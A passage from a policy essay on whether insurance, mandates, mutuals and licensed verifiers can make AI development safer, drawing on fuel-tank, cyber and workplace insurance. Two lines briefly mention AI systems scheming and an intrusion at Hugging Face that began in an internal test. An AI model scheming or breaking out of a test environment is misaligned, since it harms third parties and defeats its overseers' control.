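| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. Yin and colleagues therefore subtract the drop in Illinois from the drop in Michigan, which leaves a reduction of 1.53 leaks a year per 100 sites. They estimate that this difference amounts to about 3,200 leaks prevented in Michigan over eight years and $400 million saved in cleanup costs.

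This estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks, so the same percentage drop would reduce its total by more. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. It actually fell to 2.56, and the difference amounts to about 2,000 fewer leaks and savings of roughly $245 million. That is still a big effect, but with only three states to compare, something else that happened in Michigan could account for part of it.

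Owners with private insurance had a reason to hide leaks, since a leak raised the premium, but the researchers doubt that many did. Owners faced a federal penalty of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak, inspectors checked the site when a tank was removed, and buyers tested the soil before purchasing a gas station. Michigan's stations also closed at about the same rate as stations in the other states, so closures don't explain the difference. Michigan owners seem to have replaced or shut their most dangerous tanks sooner.

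The comparison gives good evidence that flat-rate cover weakens care and that risk-rated premiums can restore at least some of it. But because it compares two kinds of insurance, it can't show whether Michigan's tank owners took more care than they would have under liability alone, without insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that they might have, because a small gas station can escape a large fine through bankruptcy but has to pay its premium in advance.

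Risk-rated premiums don't always restore enough of the care that people stop taking once they're insured. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied traffic deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They concluded that wider insurance led to more deaths, even though car insurers charge more to drivers with bad records. Insurers in those years learned about a driver's crashes but had almost no way to see how the person drove between them.

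### What cyber insurers failed to do

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which defenses worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but insurers never did this, and that the same will probably be true of AI insurance.

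Insurers had poor data because the law required companies to report stolen personal records but not most other attacks, and many companies kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods in response to new defenses. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also knew little about individual customers. Most relied on long questionnaires because properly inspecting a large company's network takes time and expertise, and an insurer that required an inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that didn't. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe pressure from brokers and customers to keep these assessments light. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry,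 so a company that spent heavily on security might not get a lower premium.

After a breach, lawyers provided by insurers sometimes stop investigators from recording or sharing which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use those findings in court. This protects the policyholder and saves the insurer money on the current claim, but it also keeps the insurer from learning which safeguards would have prevented the breach. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, by paying for lawyers and requiring symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

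Schwarcz and Wolff's account of these obstacles is convincing, but it doesn't show that insurance had no effect on security. To show that, they would have to compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured companies. They also accept that insurers may manage some AI risks well, such as crashes by driverless cars, which are hard to hide and frequent enough to count.

### What changed after the ransomware losses

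The ransomware losses made insurers stricter. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, found that cover became harder to get. According to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), insurers now agree on requiring certain protections, including a second proof of identity and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. They have also begun scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire.

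Meeting these requirements has helped companies get insured more than it has lowered their premiums. A broker told Cybersecurity Dive that customers with this monitoring software can get cover but don't always get a lower premium or deductible. Schwarcz and Wolff seem to be right about discounts, while Trout is right that insurers found another way to apply pressure. The factory mutuals also got sprinklers installed more by threatening to refuse cover than by offering discounts.

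It is harder to say whether this prevented attacks. Riedenstein credits worried insurers with making it standard to require a second proof of identity, but software companies and governments were promoting it too. A better test would compare companies whose policies came up for renewal just after insurers adopted the requirement with similar companies whose policies came up several months later. If the early group added the protection sooner and then had fewer attacks, insurers would deserve much of the credit.

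Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, with losses under control relative to premiums, but profit is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims. If it doubles its prices, keeps the same customers and prevents no attacks, claims fall from 70% of premiums to 35%.

Cyber insurance could also increase harm to other people. Every ransom helps pay for the next attack, and the experts Mott and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether insured companies are more likely to pay one. An insurer's claims wouldn't show harm to victims it didn't cover. Many companies have no cyber policy, so Mott and colleagues conclude that insurance can at best reduce the threat for those able to get it. Even the Geneva Association, which represents insurers, calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way of improving security.

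### Trout's reply

Trout wrote his article in response to Schwarcz and Wolff. He agrees with them that insurance won't work well without help from governments, but expects AI insurers to avoid some of cyber insurers' mistakes. His employer, the AI insurance company AIUC, would benefit if he is right, though he says he finished the underlying research before joining it.

He thinks the shortage of data is a smaller problem than it seems, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. He also expects fewer intelligent adversaries than in cyber insurance, unless AI systems start scheming. Testing helps, but nobody yet knows how test failures relate to insurance claims.

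His most interesting argument is that even crude premiums can reduce harm. An insurer that charges by company size or scale of deployment doesn't reward a developer for adding safeguards, but it does make expansion more expensive. Suppose one developer causes $1 million of expected harm for every million users and another causes $3 million. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it might charge both $2 million per million users, so each would pay more as it grew. But this overcharges the careful developer and undercharges the careless one, which may well gain market share as a result. Liability alone would also make expansion more expensive, so a crude premium adds something only when a developer is judgment-proof or underestimates its risks.

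Trout concedes that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to hide evidence than to prevent accidents, and that only laws requiring disclosure can really fix this. He also favors making developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, so that lawyers would have less reason to hide evidence.

He cites as a precedent the American laws of the 1910s that made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But factories also bought new machines over those two decades, and without a group of similar factories that had no such insurance, we can't tell how much the inspectors contributed.

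### How often do insurers succeed?

The disagreement about cyber insurance is part of a longer one. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of the work of regulators and courts. An insurer has to decide which precautions are worthwhile, check whether customers take them, and work out who caused a loss. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz responded with cases in which insurers did these things badly or not at all.

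According to Trout, nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm. The two sides disagree about how often it does, and each has mostly collected examples, as Trout admits he once did. Examples can't settle the question, because each author chooses which industries to write about.

The drilling and fuel tank studies give better guidance, though there are only two. In both, the law required companies to prove that someone could pay for damage. Insurers could judge much of the risk from facts that were easy to check, such as a tank's age or a driller's record. Many of the companies were small enough to escape a large bill through bankruptcy. None of these conditions fits the leading AI developers well. They fit small developers and deployers better, provided insurers can find a fact about an AI system that predicts risk as well as a tank's age does.

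### A test for AI

A useful test would begin with decisions that a developer or deployer might make differently because of insurance.

| Decision | What to record | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The planned date, the actual date and the reason for the change | The product was going to be late anyway |
| Adding a safeguard | How often outsiders can defeat the system before and after | The safeguard stops only the attacks used in the test |
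| Narrowing an agent's permissions | Which actions the agent can take and the most each could cost | The deployer gives the same powers to another agent |

Deployers are the easier group to study because there are thousands of them. Ideally, researchers would compare similar deployers with no AI cover, AI cover without conditions, and AI cover with conditions. Deployers without cover are the baseline because they face liability alone. If deployers with unconditional cover cause more harm than the baseline, the difference is moral hazard. If deployers with conditional cover cause less harm than the baseline, insurance has had a positive net regulatory effect.

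The spread of AI exclusions could create such groups by accident. Business policies usually last a year and renew on different dates. If an insurer adds an exclusion to every policy that renews from January 2027, a hotel chain that renews in January will lose its AI cover 11 months before one that renews in December. Researchers could compare the two during those months, much as Boomhower compared drillers. They would need to check that brokers hadn't moved renewal dates to avoid the exclusion, and that the hotels knew they had lost cover. State regulators approved most but not all requests for exclusions, so researchers could also compare one insurer's customers across states.

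An insurer could run a cleaner experiment by choosing at random which customers must meet a new condition. If 2% of buildings with AI-controlled valves flood each year and a mandatory shut-off halves that rate, the insurer would need about 2,300 buildings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If the yearly risk were 0.1% instead, it would need about 47,000 in each group. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of experiment to show whether insurance prevents them.

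Researchers should measure harm rather than insurance claims. Reviewers could count serious errors in a random sample of each deployer's logs, without knowing which group the deployer belonged to. They could also plant a few harmless errors to see what share each deployer catches. The count should include damage to bystanders and losses below the deductible. Researchers should also track something the AI conditions can't affect, such as burglaries. If burglaries also fell at the companies with conditions, those companies were probably just better run.

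Reporting laws would help because insurers and their lawyers wouldn't control the data. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards. They wish the government had required reports of cyberattacks twenty years ago instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

There are too few leading developers for a statistical study, so researchers would have to look closely at individual decisions. Before talking to an insurer, a developer could give an independent party a sealed record of its planned release date, safeguards and permissions. If the insurer then demanded a change and the developer made it, anyone could later open the record to see the original plan. This would show that the insurer caused the change, which the developer's own account couldn't establish, but it wouldn't prove that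 the change prevented harm.

No published study appears to have done any of this. CSIS describes insurers that ask about AI or attach conditions to covering it, but doesn't measure whether any customer became safer as a result. There is no public record of a leading developer delaying a release because an insurer demanded it. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals. To measure the effect of those exclusions, insurers would have to start recording how their customers use AI before the policies renew, because a deployer is unlikely to remember a year later what its agents could do.

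## Choosing between voluntary cover, mandates and a shared insurer

Legislators will probably have to decide whether to require AI insurance before anyone has measured whether it makes AI safer. They can let companies choose their own cover, require every company to insure, or require only the largest developers to insure. They can instead require companies to hold enough money of their own to pay for harm they cause. The right choice depends partly on which companies could pay for the harm they might cause.

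### Who couldn't pay?

In 2025 Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any one company can buy. He thought it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups like Mistral, with revenue of about $30 million a year, probably couldn't pay it. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have needed more money from investors.

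Anthropic is no longer a doubtful case, because it has since sold shares to the public. The Associated Press reported that investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. A company can't pay claims with its market value, which would fall after a disaster, as PG&E's did. But even if Anthropic lost three-quarters of that value, it would still be worth more than $400 billion and could probably raise $20 billion.

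Some losses would be too large for any developer or insurer to cover. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital combined, less than the market value of one leading developer.

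Requiring a trillion-dollar developer to buy insurance therefore does little to help it pay claims. The case for a mandate has to rest on the other problems Trout found, such as optimism and the race for market share. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a good reason to think thin assets aren't the main problem, but it also means that an insurance premium wouldn't obviously change their plans.

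The $20 million developer in the running example, which skips both the safeguard and the insurance, is a much clearer case for a mandate. But a mandate would be less effective for small developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. An insurer can charge for such a release beforehand, but afterwards the developer can't withdraw the copies or monitor how people use them. A one-year policy may also expire before anyone misuses the model. A developer abroad with no American assets could ignore the mandate. Insurers could refuse to cover businesses that use uninsured models, but this wouldn't deter scammers, who don't buy insurance.

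### Leaving it to the market

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. In CSIS's summary of their argument, ordinary policies already pay some AI claims, and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyber insurance. Some companies are buying AI cover voluntarily. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, became an AIUC policyholder in February 2026.

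Voluntary cover lets insurers experiment and costs taxpayers nothing. But companies that are judgment-proof or optimistic about their risks see no reason to buy it, and it leaves out the worst losses. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure.

Insurers in a voluntary market also have a reason not to make their customers too safe. Once an insurer has paid to improve a customer's safety, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium, or the customer may decide it no longer needs insurance. A mandate stops the customer from dropping insurance but not from switching to the competitor.

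A government can also expand cover without requiring anyone to buy it. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that list AI as a priority for specialized insurance, with reserves to support it. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims over AI-generated content. The aim is to speed up AI adoption. Cheap cover without conditions would do that, but it would also make users less careful.

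### Making everyone insure

A broad mandate would make developers and deployers insure against most of the harm their AI systems do to others, as nearly every American state does with drivers. The bookshop would then be much more likely to get paid. Insurers would see many small claims and could learn from them. The mandate would also apply to the property company with $5 million of assets, which had too little reason to prevent a $20 million flood.

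Trout describes two possible mandates. The one he considers worse would require perhaps $100 million of cover but let insurers write many exclusions. He expects specialist insurers to compete for customers and claims data, and mostly to wait and see what goes wrong instead of studying the risks first. Policies would still exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own.

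He is probably right about the largest developers, but much of this criticism doesn't apply to deployers. An insurer can check a mechanical shut-off in an afternoon, and the property company has no captive insurer. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Compulsory bonds made Texas drilling cleaner, but compulsory car insurance seems to have increased traffic deaths. A broad mandate looks defensible for businesses whose AI controls something dangerous and whose safeguards an insurer can inspect, but it is hard to defend for a business like a hairdresser with a booking chatbot.

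### Making the largest developers share an insurer

The mandate Trout prefers would apply only to a few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover. The policy couldn't exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and the developer couldn't buy it from its own captive insurer or from a financially weak one.

After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they didn't. He expects such an association, in which the government makes insurers cover a risk together, to charge more than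 a mutual would.

A mutual would return surplus premiums to its members, and it could borrow engineers from some members to inspect others, as the nuclear industry does. It would also have no competitors to copy any safety research it paid for. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance, where insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses.

At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the cover, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A 20% discount would save a developer $24 million to $40 million, enough to pay for much better containment but probably not enough to make it postpone a model that earns billions. Refusing cover would be a far stronger threat, because a developer couldn't legally operate without the policy. The mutual would therefore in effect license AI developers, who would also be its owners.

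Trout would bar captive insurers because a company that owns its insurer can overrule it, but five developers that own a mutual can do the same together. They might inspect one another strictly, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. They might also be lenient with everyone, or find reasons to refuse a new competitor. A law like this would need to let refused applicants appeal to someone outside the industry.

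The mutual's incentive to improve safety would also depend on the liability rule. Trout points out that courts judge negligence partly by industry standards, so an insurer covering the whole industry could limit claims by keeping those standards low. It would push the worst developers to meet the existing standard, but it might resist a developer that wanted to raise it. Strict liability removes that incentive to resist, because the mutual would pay for the harm whatever the standard was.

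### Keeping the developer's own money at risk

A legislature could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. If the $20 million developer had to hold $50 million, it would buy the $300,000 safeguard to protect its own money, and no insurer would need to check anything. But holding the extra $30 million would cost $1.8 million a year if investors wanted a 10% return and the money earned 4% in safe assets. A risk-rated policy with 20% loading would cost $600,000 once the safeguard was in place, and the insurer would pay the claim.

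Asset rules would also have no effect on the largest developers, which already have enough money to meet them. Economic theory doesn't settle whether asset rules or insurance would work better for small developers. Trout notes that asset rules may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when the company mainly controls how bad the accident is.

Weil favors strict liability for harm to outsiders, backed by required insurance. According to Trout, Weil would prefer that the insurance start paying only after the developer's own assets run out. Suppose the developer with $20 million in assets buys a policy for the remaining $30 million of a $50 million loss. The table shows how much the developer would save each year by installing the safeguard.

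| Insurance | Flat premium | Risk-rated premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Full cover | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Cover above the developer's $20 million | $200,000 | $500,000 |

When an insurer can't observe the safeguard, covering all losses makes the developer less careful, but covering only losses beyond what the developer could pay does not. Weil's version is therefore a safer mandate while insurers are still learning to judge AI systems. But an accident large enough to trigger the policy would also bankrupt the developer, so companies would fight this mandate much harder than one for ordinary cover.

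### Who should hire the certifier?

Several recent proposals rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to check AI systems or developers. Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities shopped among credit-rating agencies for a favorable rating, and he expects developers to shop among verifiers in the same way.

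CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas these verifiers would need a public license and, under the Connecticut and Ohio texts, their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. But American regulators had formally recognized some rating agencies since the 1970s, and those agencies still competed on leniency. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the verifier model, funded the CSIS report. Weil adds that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would have less need for verifiers.

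Weil would have insurers either check developers themselves or hire the certifier. A certifier that wrongly passes a developer without the $300,000 safeguard keeps a client and may lose nothing, while an insurer making the same mistake would expect to pay an extra $500,000 a year in claims. He thinks Underwriters Laboratories stayed honest after manufacturers took over paying its fees because people want to buy appliances that won't hurt them, a pressure that hardly exists when an AI system mostly endangers people other than its buyers.

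Weil's argument is strongest for frequent losses. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores a missing safeguard has about an even chance of going 34 years without a claim, and by then the underwriter who approved the policy will probably have retired. Weil accepts that extreme catastrophes won't affect the premium. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks they can't price.

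Developers still hire their own evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's proposed bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That would leave most of the problem in place, because a developer could still replace a strict evaluator the following year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also relies on licensed verifiers.

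### Should only the developer be liable?

Suppose a faulty model could do $2 billion of harm, and victims could sue the developer, the cloud provider, the company that built the agent, the installer or the deployer. If each bought $2 billion of cover, insurers would have to provide $10 billion of cover for one $2 billion loss. A law could instead make only the developer liable, which lawyers call channeling. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers could put all their capacity into the developer's policy.

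Trout recommends channeling liability for catastrophes to developers, making it strict, and capping the total. He argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that deployers become less able to prevent it as AI systems become more autonomous.

Making only the developer liable is a problem when deployers can also reduce the damage. The property company can halve its neighbors' $20,000 of expected flood damage a year by spending $5,000 on the shut-off, but if only the developer is liable, protecting the neighbors saves the property company nothing. The developer would save $10,000, so it could offer a discount to customers that install a shut-off. But it would have to find out which of its customers control valves, and then check their plumbing.

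The nuclear precedent gives less support here than it seems to, because the cost of a nuclear accident falls mainly on the utilities that run the plants, and an AI developer is more like the firm that designed the reactor.

Allowing subrogation would give deployers a reason to be careful. The developer's insurer would pay the bookshop first, then recover the money from the property company if it had carelessly gone without a shut-off. The insurer could recover only for floods that a shut-off would have prevented, which cost $10,000 a year. The property company would therefore save money by installing the $5,000 shut-off if the insurer recovered more than half of that. A property company that installed one would owe nothing, and the developer's insurer would pay for the remaining floods, so the developer would still have a reason to improve the model.

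This brings back some of the lawsuits that channeling was meant to avoid, and deployers would have to insure against them. The extra cost is hardest to justify when only the developer could have prevented the harm, as in OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The cost seems worth paying for AI that runs buildings or handles a bank's payments. A legislature could channel liability only for catastrophes and leave other accidents to ordinary liability law. Even after a catastrophe, it could let the developer's insurer recover from a company that had switched off a required safeguard.

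### Pricing, lobbying and direct regulation

Critics doubt that anyone can price these risks. Trout answers that a government agency would know just as little, and Weil that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover. The insurer could base that price on the computing power used in training, test results and how widely people use the model. It could also charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, so developers would save money by being more open.

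Insurers can overlook unfamiliar threats, though. Trout reports that life insurers, which had planned for pandemics, came through Covid-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. He suggests that the law should make AI insurers search systematically for such threats.

High premiums could also keep out new developers. Weil says the system is working if it slows down a company that can't afford cover for its practices. That is persuasive when the premium reflects expected harm, but early premiums would also reflect insurers' ignorance and the cost of inspections, which a company with $30 million of revenue would find much harder to bear than Google would. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a developer's activity. He also thinks that allowing captives would hurt small developers, because the largest developers would insure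 themselves and leave the rest without a workable market.

Insurers might lobby to limit developers' liability, since that would reduce claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. In California's wildfire dispute, insurers fought to preserve liability so they could recover what they had paid out. A mutual owned by AI developers would have different lobbying incentives, because weaker liability would reduce both its owners' premiums and their uninsured losses.

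A working insurance scheme could also lead legislators to think they needn't regulate. Trout thinks insurance and regulation can support each other, and notes that car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Conversely, Weil and Arnold warn against exempting developers from liability because they meet modest transparency or testing rules. They would let businesses divide liability by contract but protect outsiders' claims, because outsiders had no chance to negotiate.

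Many people want rules that insurers can't supply. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI joined other organizations in asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which nonprofits ask a court to stop five companies from developing their most advanced models further. An unlawful project would remain unlawful even if an insurer paid the damages.

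### What lawmakers have proposed

None of CSIS's four proposals would require anyone to buy insurance. Besides the incident database, CSIS wants state insurance commissioners to review AI exclusions together and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber losses from 2019. The commissioners could start their review without a new law. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophes. In a sketch it cites, private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool the next tens of billions, and the government the rest. Finally, it wants governments to license verifiers. Only the licensing proposal has become law, in Connecticut.

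As of mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three main bills compared that December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would all leave stronger state laws in place.

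| Proposal | What matters for insurance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Uses outside verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards | House bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release, also using outside verifiers | Senate bill, not law |
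| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft announced in October |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Licenses up to five verifiers, whose findings count as evidence in court | Law, with a pilot from July 2027 |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | Presumes that a verified company isn't liable for the harms checked | In committee in early August |
| California SB 813 | Would have shielded certified developers from liability | Failed this session |

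Hashim and colleagues list no insurance requirement among the main provisions of the three federal bills. Weil says that an amendment to the FRONTIER Act would be enough to link verification to insurance.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to help insurers recover their losses. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Its liability rule seems to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, but how much the rule would help insurers depends on whether the final text covers purely financial losses. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

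Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act has a similar aim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause. Either bill could give large developers a stronger reason to be careful even without an insurance mandate, because they can pay damages. A developer with $20 million would still have too little to lose for liability alone to make it careful enough.

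Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, and its reward for certification could work against the insurer's incentives. Suppose a deployer's AI causes $1 million of expected harm a year and victims win half of their cases. If a certificate led courts to reject half of the claims that would otherwise succeed, the deployer's expected liability would fall from $500,000 to $250,000, even if the certified system was no safer. An insurer might then offer a discount for the certificate even though harm had not fallen. The law requires the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent, so the university could compare how often certified and uncertified systems hurt people and how often their deployers win in court.
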